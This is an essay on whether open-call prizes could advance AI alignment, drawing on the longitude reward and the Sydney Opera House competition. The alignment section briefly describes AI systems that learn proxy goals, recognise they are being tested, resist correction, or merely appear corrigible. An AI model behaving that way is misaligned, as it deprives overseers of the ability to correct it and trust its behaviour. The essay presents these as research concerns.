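# Open-call prizes for AI safety ideas: who enters, how good the winners are, and what the longitude reward and the Sydney Opera House competition predict

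## Open calls, prizes and the alignment problem

An open call is a published problem that anyone may answer, with a stated reward for the best answer or the first adequate one. Governments, companies and charities have issued them for at least three centuries, on subjects including navigation at sea, brushes to replace the children who swept chimneys, driverless cars and the design of public buildings. According to a literature review by Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than a hundred prizes, the practice declined in the early twentieth century, when patents and research grants became the usual ways of supporting inventors, and revived from the 1990s. The prize sector remains small. In *Innovation inducement prizes*, the economist Heidi Williams cites a 2009 estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for the whole sector, in a year when American universities spent $55 billion on research.

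People working on AI safety have also taken up prizes. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers a first prize of $20,000, with a deadline of 1 May 2027, for research on how AI systems treat one another, partly to bring new people into the field. In a forum post, *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) considered a hypothetical prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, which means making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. What either prize could achieve depends on the form of the reward and on how anyone would recognise a good answer.

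### Four forms of reward

Funders reward this kind of work in four main ways.

| Form | When does the funder pay? | For what? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | After the work | Meeting a target that the organiser published in advance | Judges or testers applying that target |
| Ideas competition | After the proposal, before anyone carries it out | The best proposal | A jury |
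| Retrospective award | After the work | Finished work that no published target had asked for | A committee, or sometimes one person |
| Grant | Before the work | A plan and the applicant's record | The funder's reviewers |

Economists call a prize for a finished product a "pull" mechanism and a grant, which subsidises the work, a "push" mechanism. An ideas competition fits neither label well, because it pays winners for work they have already done, but the organiser is buying a plan that has not yet produced results.

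The Longitude Prize on AMR (antimicrobial resistance, microbes' ability to survive drugs meant to kill them), a recent inducement prize, offered £8 million to the first team to build a device that could tell within an hour whether a patient had a bacterial or a viral infection, so that doctors could stop giving antibiotics to people who did not need them. Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) recounts that the organisers did not know whether anyone would win. They opened the competition in 2014 and paid the company Sysmex Astrego in 2024, after long trials in doctors' surgeries.

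Even when a prize has a definite target, someone has to decide whether an entrant has met it. This should be easiest in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, after which the institute published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). Software has verified each logical step, but *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the institute does not consider this enough to satisfy its rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and a decision by an expert committee (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

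AI Alignment Awards was an ideas competition on two open problems in alignment. It invited new research proposals, required no experience in the field and advertised prizes of up to $100,000. The judges chose seven of the 118 submissions for final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000.

Retrospective awards range from the Nobel Prizes to small funds like the one managed by Max Harms, an alignment researcher. He gave out $27,000 for existing work in July 2026, and *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced another $48,000 that September. Of the $48,000, $14,000 went to Rubi Hudson for a paper that came out in 2025, before the fund existed, so the award cannot have prompted the paper. The usual complaint about retrospective awards is that they don't prompt the work they reward. A contributor to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* could not see how recognition prizes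 would produce research on a specific problem. Harms, who chose the winners alone, hopes to make the awards regular and large enough for researchers to aim at them. If he succeeds, they will resemble an inducement prize with a loosely worded target.

The largest sums for alignment in these examples came as grants. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for a £27 million programme. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed feasibility, novelty and each team's capability, among other things, and shortlisted 101 applications. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose the 60 projects, with only the plans and the people behind them to judge.

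### What the organiser gains and what the entrant risks

The economic case for a prize is that the funder doesn't need to know in advance who can solve the problem or what the work will cost. A grant-maker has to judge both before the work starts, although applicants know more about them and have every reason to sound confident. A prize organiser sets a goal and a sum. Entrants choose their own methods and pay for their own work, and if everyone fails the prize money isn't spent. The economist Brian Wright formalised this argument in 1983. According to Challenge Works' summary, his model favours contracts or grants for predictable, incremental work, and prizes for difficult tasks where capable researchers are scarce or hard to identify.

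Entrants sometimes spend far more than they can expect to win. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to reach space twice within two weeks, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win it. With equal chances, each team could expect about $385,000 from the purse, against an average outlay of more than $3.8 million, so the prize money alone cannot explain why they entered. Reputation and the prospect of a market explain more of it, and the winner secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic shortly afterwards. A similar imbalance appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the computing cost an estimated $10 million or more, ten times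 the prize, which the company said it would not seek. The organiser of an alignment prize should be careful about expecting entrants to spend so much relative to the purse. A researcher with a theory of how to control future AI systems has no comparable market to sell to, and the nearest equivalent is probably a job offer or a grant.

Competitors must also have spent some of that $100 million solving the same engineering problems as one another. Rivals for a prize have a motive to keep early results secret, whereas grants may encourage researchers to share them. But Williams also says that an important problem may benefit from several teams following different leads at once.

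Paying only for results is less useful if the organiser has specified the wrong result. In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications the next year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 of the machines by 1997. Sales fell short, which many observers blamed on the price, and Whirlpool never collected. The specifications were a proxy target, a measurable goal that stands in for the one the organiser cares about. The utilities wanted efficient refrigerators in people's kitchens, and the sales condition kept them from paying for a model that met the specifications but sold too few units. Such a safeguard is rarely available in basic research, and Williams finds widespread agreement that prizes suit basic research badly because nobody can define the desired discovery in advance.

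Economic theory has not identified a mechanism that is best in general either. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that none exists and that comparisons make sense only within a particular creative setting. Rietzke (2015) showed in a model that a grant may be the best choice even when the funder can neither tell good researchers from poor ones nor see how hard they work, conditions that seem to favour a prize.

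A prize pays only for success, which protects the organiser but leaves entrants to bear the financial risk. Suppose a researcher has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million and would have to spend $60,000 of savings to try. The expected winnings are $100,000, so the attempt is a good bet on average. But nine times out of ten the researcher loses the $60,000, and someone without that much money cannot try at all. An engineer whose employer pays for the time has the same chance of winning while still drawing a salary. OscarD makes this objection to AI safety prizes, arguing that would-be innovators may be too poor or too risk-averse to pursue them. Academics have a similar problem, since they may be able to finish work aimed at a prize only where it complements research that already has other funding.

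So a call that is nominally open to everyone may exclude some of the people it was meant to reach. Grants also exclude people, by rejecting applicants or closing to applications. In the first grant round of Harms's fund, more than 100 applicants asked for about $2.5 million, and eight received a total of $132,000. Harms's *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, which reports these figures, also notes "a dependency on grants like this one" for one recipient, an independent researcher. AISI has closed its programme to applications, and AISI's *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

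Organisers can reduce the problem by combining prizes with grants. The AMR prize included three rounds of seed funding for promising teams. The National Academies' *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* records that John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the longitude problem, lived for years on research grants from the reward's administrators. An ideas competition requires less work from entrants, since writing a proposal may take weeks while building and testing the solution would take years, but it gives the organiser much less evidence for choosing a winner.

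### The alignment problem

AISI describes alignment research as looking for ways to make AI do what people intend without causing damage along the way, and to keep people able to supervise and control it. The difficulty starts with training, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it as rules. A model can score well because it has learned the intended goal, or because it has learned something else that happened to go along with that goal during training. Hudson points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further changes to its goals.

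A fault in a weak system need not matter much, because the developers can notice it and train the system again. A more capable system might recognise that it is being tested, or might be able to prevent the correction. Success with current models is therefore limited evidence about later ones, and AISI warns that methods which work now "may not hold up tomorrow". In the worst case that alignment researchers describe, people permanently lose control of the more capable systems.

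*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) makes the kind of proposal that someone might send to an open call. A corrigible AI lets people correct it. Potham and Harms would give an AI a single overriding aim, to empower designated people to guide, correct and control it, whereas other approaches try to give it good values. They hope that an AI with no competing aims would have no reason to resist being shut down.

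A judge would struggle to find out whether this proposal works. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, there were no benchmarks or training runs that tested the idea. In 2026 Harms's fund granted $35,000 to Ian Kahn, who is building simulated situations to measure corrigibility and will try to train openly available models to have it. Experiments like Kahn's can count against the proposal, for instance if the trained models resist correction anyway. Good results would be harder to interpret, because a model that accepts every correction in a simulation may have acquired the intended aim or may have learned how to behave in tests of this sort. Harms lists among the risks of the research that AI developers might use it to make their systems seem corrigible when they are not. The proposal is meant to work on systems more capable than today's, in situations where they could successfully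 resist correction. Nobody can test that yet, and by the time somebody can, a failure might do great harm.

Anyone planning an open call on alignment therefore needs to know whether open calls bring in solutions from outside the usual research community, from people far from the field in expertise or in standing and contacts. They also need to know what happens when nobody can check the solutions quickly, so that judges know which entry persuades them but not which one does what it promises. The British longitude reward of 1714 and the Sydney Opera House competition of 1956 are useful to compare because both opened a hard problem to anyone but rewarded different stages of the work. Parliament offered its money for a measured result at sea, while the Sydney jury awarded its prize at the start of the work, for a drawing.

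## The longitude reward of 1714: a measurable target and a disputed test

Sailors in 1714 could find their latitude, how far north or south they were, from the height of the sun or the stars. To find their longitude, how far east or west they were, they had to compare the local time, which they could get from the sun, with the time at the port they had left. The earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west, and a navigator could convert the difference between the two times into degrees. But nobody had a reliable way of knowing the port's time after several weeks at sea.

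Spain, France and the Dutch Republic had offered rewards for a way to find longitude at sea, but had not received a usable one. In 1713 two mathematicians, William Whiston and Humphry Ditton, began campaigning publicly for a British reward. They blamed ignorance of longitude for the wreck of a fleet off the Isles of Scilly in 1707, in which about 2,000 sailors died. Baker (2014), in *Finding latitude in longitude*, thinks they were wrong about the cause, though popular accounts still repeat their explanation. Parliament heard evidence from Isaac Newton and others, and passed the Longitude Act in July 1714.

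### The terms of the Act

The clause transcribed in Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Act 3* set three sums, according to how accurate the method was.

| Reward | Largest error in longitude | The same error in time | Average daily error over six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 1 degree (60 geographical miles) | 4 minutes | 5.7 seconds |
| £15,000 | two-thirds of a degree (40 miles) | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
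| £20,000 | half a degree (30 miles) | 2 minutes | 2.9 seconds |

The last column is for an entrant who used a clock on a voyage of about six weeks from Britain to the West Indies. Half a degree of longitude equals two minutes of time, and an error of 120 seconds over 42 days is about 2.9 seconds a day.

A clock could gain or lose much more than that and still win if it did so steadily. The clockmaker John Harrison, in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), called the steady daily gain or loss the clock's rate. If a navigator knows before sailing that a clock gains 17 seconds a day, he can subtract almost 12 minutes from its reading after 42 days. But if the clock gained 20 seconds a day on the voyage, the correction is 126 seconds too small, and the clock just misses the top reward.

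The top reward was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to *Book spotlight* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Physics. The Astronomer Royal, who ran the observatory at Greenwich, earned £100 a year.

Inventors would receive half their reward when the commissioners whom the Act appointed as judges agreed that the method protected ships within 80 miles of the shore, and the other half after a successful voyage to the West Indies. If five commissioners thought a proposal promising, they could order payments for trials, up to £2,000 in total. The commissioners could also give smaller rewards for methods that missed all three targets but were of "considerable Use to the Publick". So the Act combined an inducement prize with a small fund for grants. It also required the commissioners to decide, after any trial, whether a method was "Practicable", but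 did not define the word. Fifty years later, the commissioners relied on that word to withhold half of Harrison's money.

Parliament already knew the most likely answers. The Act's preamble describes several existing methods as "true in Theory, though very Difficult in Practice" (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Longitude Act 1*). According to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, Newton told a parliamentary committee that a watch could in principle be used to find longitude. But nobody had yet made one that could cope with a ship's motion, heat, cold, damp, and the differences in gravity between latitudes. *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) rejects the common claim that Newton wrongly backed astronomy against clocks. Newton argued that a clock alone could never be enough, and he was right, because the navigator also has to find the local time. Since the Act rewarded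 a result, people could compete for the same money with an improved old method or a new one.

### Who answered, and how the commissioners sorted the answers

Whiston and Ditton lobbied for the reward with their own method in mind. Ships anchored along the main sea routes would fire shells at regular intervals, to burst at 6,440 feet. A passing crew would time the gap between the flash and the bang to work out its distance from a ship whose position it knew. Newton objected that a crew that had already lost its longitude could not recover it this way. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022), by the historian Anton Howes, recounts that the two men spent much of the following decades trying to win. Whiston also tried using the earth's magnetism, and helped make some of the first maps of how compass readings vary from place to place.

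The call drew many kinds of people. Schaffer finds religious pamphleteers, shoe manufacturers, East India Company employees and German professors in the surviving papers. Historians know of only two women who sent in proposals, Jane Squire and Elizabeth Johnson. In 1806 Charles Grant, a refugee from the French Revolution, proposed towing instruments behind a ship to measure its path. In 1824 Samuel Parlour, who worked at the East India Company's military college, designed a shoulder-mounted frame to steady a telescope, so that sailors could tell the time from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. The commissioners rejected it after sea trials. Others wrote in about perpetual motion or squaring the circle.

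The most famous absurd scheme called for a wounded dog on every ship, which would howl at noon when somebody at home dipped its old bandage in a "powder of sympathy". It probably does not belong on the list, because Royal Museums Greenwich dates it to 1688, 26 years before the Act, and reports that historians now read it as satire.

The German mathematician Tobias Mayer made one of the two serious contributions. The moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so sailors anywhere can use its distance from a given star as a clock. Mayer's tables predicted the moon's motion accurately enough for a navigator to measure that distance at sea and work out the time at Greenwich. But the distance was difficult to measure precisely enough. Harrison, a rival, pointed out that an error of one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, makes the longitude wrong by about half a degree, the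 largest error allowed for the top reward. He also calculated that sailors could not use the method at all for six days a month, when the moon is too near the sun, and could not use it in practice on another thirteen, when they would have to sight a star and the horizon in the dark.

Harrison made the other serious contribution. He was a carpenter from a Lincolnshire village with little formal education, though that did not necessarily make him an outsider. He came to London in about 1730 and called on Edmond Halley, the Astronomer Royal. Halley was one of the commissioners, but he advised Harrison to raise money elsewhere and build a clock before approaching them. Harrison finished his first sea clock, now known as H1, in 1735, and it weighed about 35 kilograms.

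By then the reward had been open for 21 years, and as far as anyone can tell, the commissioners had never met as a group. The Act named about two dozen admirals, politicians, professors and other officials, but gave them no staff and no instruction to act as one body. Baker reports that some of them thought it neither possible nor desirable to consider every proposal. Most inventors therefore went to the people who had always dealt with such proposals, chiefly the Astronomer Royal, the Royal Society and the Admiralty. A 1997 MacTutor page describes a secretary who sifted the proposals and a commission that met three times a year to discuss the best of them, but later archival work has overturned that account.

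Howes counts more than a hundred weak proposals that individual commissioners turned down in this way before their first recorded meeting, on 30 July 1737. More happened in those 23 years than the official minutes show. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records sea trials before 1737, which dropped out of the board's history because the Astronomer Royal and the Admiralty ran them with money from outside the board.

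With no common procedure, a proposer's backers mattered a great deal. Failed and fraudulent projects were common at the time, and according to AIP the search for longitude had acquired a cranky reputation, much like the search for perpetual motion. Harrison overcame this with a certificate asking for a trial of his clock, signed in 1735 by four astronomers and the instrument maker George Graham. Bennett (2014), in *James Short and John Harrison*, credits that certificate with bringing about the commissioners' first meeting. A good idea from someone without such backers might have got no further than one commissioner. We can't know how many good ideas stopped there, because the rejected ideas were never tested.

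The board's sorting became more orderly in its last decades, when it separated projects it considered impossible or unsound from those that were simply outside its remit (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Institution Weighed Down by Impractical Proposals?*). From the 1840s onwards, George Airy, a later Astronomer Royal, rearranged the board's papers and labelled whole volumes "impracticable". His labels have made the entries look madder than they did to their first readers.

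### Testing Harrison's watch

The commissioners and Harrison worked together well for more than twenty years, according to *The Board of Longitude* (2025), the first book-length history of the commissioners, by Alexi Baker, Richard Dunn and three other historians. Its account is more complicated than the popular one from Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995), in which jealous astronomers obstruct a lone genius.

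The cooperation began after a first trial that may have gone badly. In 1736 the navy carried H1 to Lisbon and back. Documents described in History Today's *Longitude* indicate that the clock reached Lisbon with an error far larger than the Act would have allowed, and that nobody reported this at the time. On the return voyage Harrison correctly told the captain that the ship was about 150 kilometres west of where the captain thought it was, and historians long assumed that the clock had performed well throughout. If the commissioners did not know about the error, they made their first grant believing that the clock had performed better than it had. Harrison asked them for money to build a better clock rather than for a voyage to the West Indies, and they gave him £250, with another £250 to follow when he delivered it.

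He built two more large clocks, the second of which took him 19 years. He then set them aside for a watch about 12 centimetres across, now known as H4. In 1761 his son William took it to Jamaica on a warship, the *Deptford*. According to MacTutor, it lost 5 seconds on the way, one twenty-fourth of what the top reward allowed.

Calculating such a figure requires the true time at both ends of the voyage, established from observations of the sun. The commissioners appointed three people to do the calculations, refused to let Harrison name someone to check them, and announced that the watch had not kept within the limits. Two astronomers among the commissioners objected that the observers at Portsmouth had moved an instrument between their morning and afternoon readings. Harrison says that he saw the calculations only three years later, when the House of Commons demanded them, and that two of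 the three proved nothing while the third supported him. This is Harrison's own account, but it shows how much judgement went into applying a target that Parliament had stated in miles.

While the two sides argued about a second voyage, Parliament passed *An Act for the encouragement of John Harrison* (1763) to get him to publish his invention. A special commission was to decide whether he had explained the watch fully. Among other things, it required that workmen make duplicates. Harrison said he could not afford this and went ahead with the second trial instead.

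This time he tried to settle the consequences in advance by asking for a line in the instructions saying that he would receive the reward "without further Trouble" if the watch succeeded. Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, told William that the line would be mere tautology. William sailed for Barbados in March 1764 and found that the board had sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to determine the island's longitude, for comparison with the watch's result. Maskelyne was a leading advocate of the lunar method, and William protested that Maskelyne was not impartial. Maskelyne, who was ill, asked for someone else to make the observations.

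H4 lost 54 seconds over the five-month journey, about a third of a second a day. Harrison had stated before the voyage how he expected the watch to vary, and with his corrections the error fell to 15 seconds. The test was longer, and the result much better, than the 1714 Act required. The commissioners certified that the watch had kept time "considerably within the nearest Limits" of the Act.

The commissioners did not pay Harrison the £20,000. At their request, Parliament passed a new Act in 1765 that split the reward in two. Harrison would get the first £10,000, less what he had already received towards it, once he had explained the watch under oath and handed over all four of his timekeepers. He would get the rest once he had made more watches and satisfied the commissioners that they worked. The Act did not specify how many watches he had to make or how they would be tested.

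In August 1765 Harrison took H4 apart in front of Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, and six other experts, who certified that he had answered all their questions. He received £7,500. He had wanted secrecy so that he could also claim foreign rewards, but within a month one of the experts had published a description in the newspapers. The board printed his drawings and kept the watch, refusing to lend it back when he wanted his workmen to use it as a pattern for the copies. He had to wait seven months to learn that the board wanted two copies, and another eleven to learn that it would test them for ten months at Greenwich in Maskelyne's care, then for two months on a ship anchored in the Downs, off the coast of Kent.

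Meanwhile Maskelyne tested H4 itself at Greenwich from May 1766. He concluded that it could not be relied on to give longitude to within one degree over six weeks, let alone half a degree, but that it would be valuable alongside the lunar method. The watch had been gaining nearly 20 seconds a day. Harrison replied that he had changed its rate while experimenting on it after the dismantling, and that Maskelyne should have measured the new rate before judging the watch. He also complained that the watch lay in a glazed box in a sunny window while the thermometer hung in the shade, and that only Maskelyne held the key to the clock used for comparison.

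The complaint about the rate is partly justified. Harrison calculated a rate of 16.9 seconds a day from six weeks in July and August. He claimed that with this correction the watch stayed within the limits in every other six-week period, except when it was freezing or Maskelyne had stood the watch on edge. He got the same result using an average over the whole trial. But a navigator leaving port cannot know an average that includes the months ahead, so only the first calculation resembles what would happen at sea.

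Harrison made one of the two copies, finishing it in his late seventies. George III took up his case and oversaw a separate test. The board never awarded Harrison the second half of the reward, but in 1773 Parliament granted him a further £8,750. This brought the total he had received since 1737, including grants and expenses, to £23,065.

### Was one good watch enough?

The board had serious reasons for doubt in 1764, which an essay on OUPblog sets out. The 1714 Act required a method "Practicable and Useful at Sea" but made a single voyage the test, and one watch could have done well on one voyage by luck. Even if H4 was as good as it looked, its performance might have depended on Harrison's exceptional skill. The navy needed watches that ordinary competent makers could produce in quantity at a reasonable price.

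Luck is a poor explanation for H4's performance, unless the Jamaica figure was badly wrong. A mediocre watch might have errors over a voyage that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 120 seconds, the largest error allowed for the top reward. It would pass a one-voyage test about two times in three, so the commissioners were right that Parliament had set a weak test. But it would come within 5 seconds on only about 3 voyages in 100 and within 54 seconds on about 35 in 100, so it would match both of H4's results roughly once in ninety attempts.

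That does not show whether anyone else could make one. Bennett shows that the astronomers on the board had reason to worry, because several of them made their own telescope mirrors and knew how hard it was to put manual skill into words. Newton had written that practice would teach mirror polishing better than his description could. Harrison was unusually bad at explaining himself. When he published a book without help in 1775, a reviewer printed passages from it together with translations.

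Harrison answered that Parliament had published the terms and he had met them. He asked why the original Act had specified a trial at all if the commissioners could add whatever conditions they liked. He offered to let a court decide, but the Act of 1765 removed the question from the courts. He also thought the new conditions were beside the point, because making more watches himself would prove only that a man who had made one could make another. Thomas Mudge, one of the watchmakers who had seen H4 taken apart, had told the House of Commons that he could make such watches as well as Harrison could.

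The board got better evidence by paying another maker, Larcum Kendall, who had also been present at the dismantling, to build a close copy of H4. James Cook took the copy on his voyage to the Antarctic and the Pacific between 1772 and 1775. He had been sceptical at first, but the Naval Historical Society of Australia quotes him calling the watch "our never-failing guide". Kendall's copy showed that another expert could reproduce Harrison's work, but it cost £500, and Harrison had predicted a price of about £100 once workshops divided up the labour.

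The board's doubts about production proved justified, since H4 never went into regular manufacture. John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw developed a cheaper and rather different chronometer late in the century, and the Royal Navy did not carry chronometers in home waters until 1840 or later. Some contemporaries did not think the problem was solved even after Parliament had paid. Royal Museums Greenwich (2012) quotes an almanac of 1774 in which a supposed naval officer complains that only "Longitude Schemers" had profited from the search.

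The voyage to the West Indies was therefore a proxy target. It tested one instrument on one voyage, whereas Parliament wanted safer ships. The utilities behind the refrigerator prize faced the same gap, but they announced their sales condition at the start. The longitude commissioners introduced their extra condition after Harrison had spent most of his working life trying to meet the original one. I think the board was right that one successful trial didn't show the instrument would make ships safer in general, but Harrison was right that he had met the original terms.

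Both of them could think so because the 1714 Act asked for a practicable method but described a test that could not show that a method was practicable.

The judges' own interests made the quarrel worse. James Bradley, Astronomer Royal until 1762 and so a commissioner, reportedly complained that he and Mayer would have shared £10,000 but for Harrison's "blasted watch". Harrison accused Maskelyne of having money at stake in the lunar tables. Maskelyne insisted that he had never profited from his extra work on them, and Howes presents him as an energetic scientist who wanted more data. Both men may have been honest, but few people understood the problem well enough to judge a solution, and several of those who did had spent years on a competing one.

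The two methods worked well together at sea. On Cook's expeditions the navigators estimated their position from speed and heading for a few days at a time, took a fix with the watch every few weeks, and periodically used the moon to reset the watch. Mayer's widow received £3,000 for his tables, and from 1767 Maskelyne published an annual *Nautical Almanac* based on them.

Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* that the judges became a standing board only between the early 1760s and 1773, largely because they had to defend their decisions about Harrison, Mayer and Christopher Irwin, who had invented a chair for observing Jupiter's moons from a moving ship. The board began to meet regularly and hired a secretary to keep its papers in order. Harrison and his supporters lobbied Parliament and published pamphlets, and they were much more effective campaigners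 than the popular story of a solitary craftsman suggests.

### What the money did

Howes argues that the £20,000 reward did little and that smaller payments accounted for most of the progress. The reward was on offer for 23 years before anyone produced something worth a meeting. Mayer, who was born nine years after the Act, sent in his tables 41 years after it, and only because his friends kept urging him. Harrison, by contrast, lived on the commissioners' grants for decades. OUPblog puts these at £4,000 by 1760, and Oikofuge's *Two books about longitude* gives £3,250 over 24 years. Either figure is more than thirty times the Astronomer Royal's annual salary. The 1714 Act had named "want of money for trials and experiments" as an obstacle.

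Howes concludes from this that prizes are better at refining known methods than at producing new ones. His modern example is CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that has been held every two years since 1994. It has brought large improvements with clear benchmarks and no major cash prize. If he is right, the longitude reward is weak evidence that a large sum will bring in an entirely new idea, since Newton had already listed the winning idea.

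The case for the grants is convincing, but the case against the large sum is less so. Harrison built H1 with money from backers before the commissioners gave him anything, and both he and his backers knew about the £20,000. He later wrote that he had worked for nearly forty years "on the Faith of an Act of Parliament" and had given up other ways of making a living. He was claiming the money at the time, so he had good reason to say this, but it is the most direct evidence of his motives. Howes himself admits that too little is known of Harrison's early life to be sure. The long wait is weaker evidence than it seems, because Harrison began adapting his clocks for the sea in 1726 and needed nine years to finish the first. The grants and the reward also came from the same Act, so there is no historical case of one without the other.

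Nicholas (2015), in *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, used new data on makers of marine chronometers and found that the timing of the board's progress payments had no systematic effect on whether inventors entered or took out patents. The abstract of the published version, *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017), is more favourable and argues that the prize "spurred entry by key inventors" and that the progress payments helped to fund research.

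The two statements are compatible. Paying Harrison could keep him working without persuading any other clockmaker to start, and the promise of £20,000 could attract a few important people without causing a surge of entrants visible in the data. Together, the two statements support Howes's view of what grants do for someone already at work, but count against his view of whether the reward attracted anyone. However, the 2017 claim about key inventors concerns only a few people and is more an argument about their motives than a statistical result. The data also cover only chronometer makers, so they cannot show what drew Mayer, Squire or the many others who proposed something else.

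Both versions find that chronometer makers patented heavily, which the Longitude Act did not forbid. Burton and Nicholas argue that patents encouraged inventors to disclose their methods, whereas the board had to go back to Parliament to get Harrison to disclose his. After the board closed in 1828, patenting increased further and makers kept improving the chronometer without the prospect of a £20,000 reward.

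## The Sydney Opera House competition: a jury chooses an untested concept

In January 1957, four judges in Sydney awarded first prize in a competition to design an opera house, and the job itself, to a Danish architect who had submitted twelve drawings. The judges had set aside ten days and had nothing to test, whereas the longitude commissioners had argued for years over a watch that had already crossed the Atlantic.

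The English conductor Eugene Goossens had been campaigning for a new hall since 1947, when he took over the Sydney Symphony Orchestra and found it playing in the town hall. Joseph Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, backed the campaign in 1954. The architects' institute advised him to hold an open competition, but its members disagreed about who should be allowed to enter. According to Carter and Tyrrell's *The Sydney Opera House*, one member, Walter Bunning, wanted to admit only Australians. George Molnar, a lecturer and newspaper cartoonist, argued for admitting architects from any country. He wrote that an organiser who invites a few architects reaches only those already expected to do well, and "the magnificent, lonely ideas may still escape". He conceded that an open competition would mean more work for the judges, and that some of the architects they most wanted might not enter.

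### The Brown Book

Cahill launched the competition on 15 February 1956. Guiding Architects' *The Brown Book* describes the rules, which came in a booklet of about 25 pages known from its cover as the Brown Book. Entrants paid £10 to register, and the first prize was £5,000 in Australian pounds. Entries were anonymous and identified to the judges by number. Entrants did not need to be registered as architects in New South Wales or to have designed anything similar. The competition had a single stage, so the winner got the commission straight away, and the jury could not ask a few finalists for engineering drawings and costings before choosing.

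*Sydney Opera House*, the NSW Government's heritage register entry, calls the competition brief "visionary but vague". The organisers set no budget or timetable. In one paragraph on cost, they asked competitors to remember "the necessity for sound judgement as to the financial implications". Photographs of the site, a harbour headland called Bennelong Point, filled most of the brief's pages. An appendix listed the building requirements, including a large hall for about 3,000 people and a small one for about 1,200, for uses ranging from opera and symphony concerts to mass meetings.

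According to Carter and Tyrrell, 881 competitors from 45 countries registered, but only about a quarter of them sent in a design. At £10 each, the registration fees would have come to £8,810, more than the first prize. The State Archives put the number of entries at 233, according to Museums of History NSW's *Sydney Opera House drawings*, while the Opera House gives about 220 in one place and "more than 223", from 28 countries, in another. On any of these counts, if the judges worked eight hours a day for all ten days, they had a little over 20 minutes for each entry. The rules promised an award within eight weeks of the closing date, "or as soon as possible", according to Museums of History NSW's *An International Competition for a National Opera House at Bennelong Point*.

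### The jury and its report

Harry Ashworth, the professor of architecture at Sydney University, organised the competition, chaired the jury and chose the other three judges. None of the four was an engineer. Ashworth had already had his students design an opera house for the same site, with Goossens acting as the client. Cobden Parkes was the state's government architect. Leslie Martin, from Cambridge, had helped design the Royal Festival Hall in London and was the only judge with experience of buildings for performance. Eero Saarinen, a Finnish-American architect, was the most eminent of the four and was then working on an airport terminal in New York with a wing-shaped concrete roof.

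The judges chose entry 218, by Jørn Utzon, who was 38 and had built nothing larger than housing projects. Sydney Opera House's *Jørn Utzon AC* quotes their report, which calls the design "capable of becoming one of the great buildings of the world" and acknowledges that it was controversial. In another passage, quoted by Time, the judges called the drawings "simple to the point of being diagrammatic". Google Arts & Culture's *Jørn Utzon's Competition Entry* notes that the sketches had no walls to keep the weather out, and that Utzon had not asked an engineer whether the structure would stand up. Second prize went to a group from Philadelphia and third to an English partnership. *Sydney's Future Opera House*, a newspaper report from September 1957, describes the exteriors of both designs as less unusual.

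Some of the design's merits were visible on paper. People would see the building from the water, from the opposite shore and from above, and Utzon had treated the roof as a façade. He also handled the movement of large audiences well, by putting the two halls side by side on an enormous stepped platform that people could approach or leave from any side. *This Opera House*, by the architect and critic Robin Boyd (1965), contrasted this with the tangle of stairs and corridors in some of the other entries. A competent judge could compare the entries on points like these in 20 minutes.

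A few days after the announcement, Ashworth explained the jury's priorities in a newspaper article, *Sydney Opera House Competition*. He wrote that all architectural competitions are a gamble and that this one had succeeded. He took it for granted that any building must function, but he considered a magnificent general concept the first requirement and the means of achieving it "a secondary issue". At the end of the article he called the winning design "a practical solution to the problem", though he had no evidence for that yet.

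### Did one judge choose the winner?

No precise record survives of how the four men reached their decision. In the usual story, Saarinen arrived late, found the shortlist disappointing, and pulled Utzon's drawings out of a pile that the others had already rejected. Ashworth denied this and said that the entry had particularly impressed Martin well before Saarinen arrived. The Opera House's page on Utzon reports both the story and the denial. *Noting the Winning Design*, a Google Arts & Culture exhibit that Opera House staff helped to create, describes the story as "likely to have been at least close to the truth".

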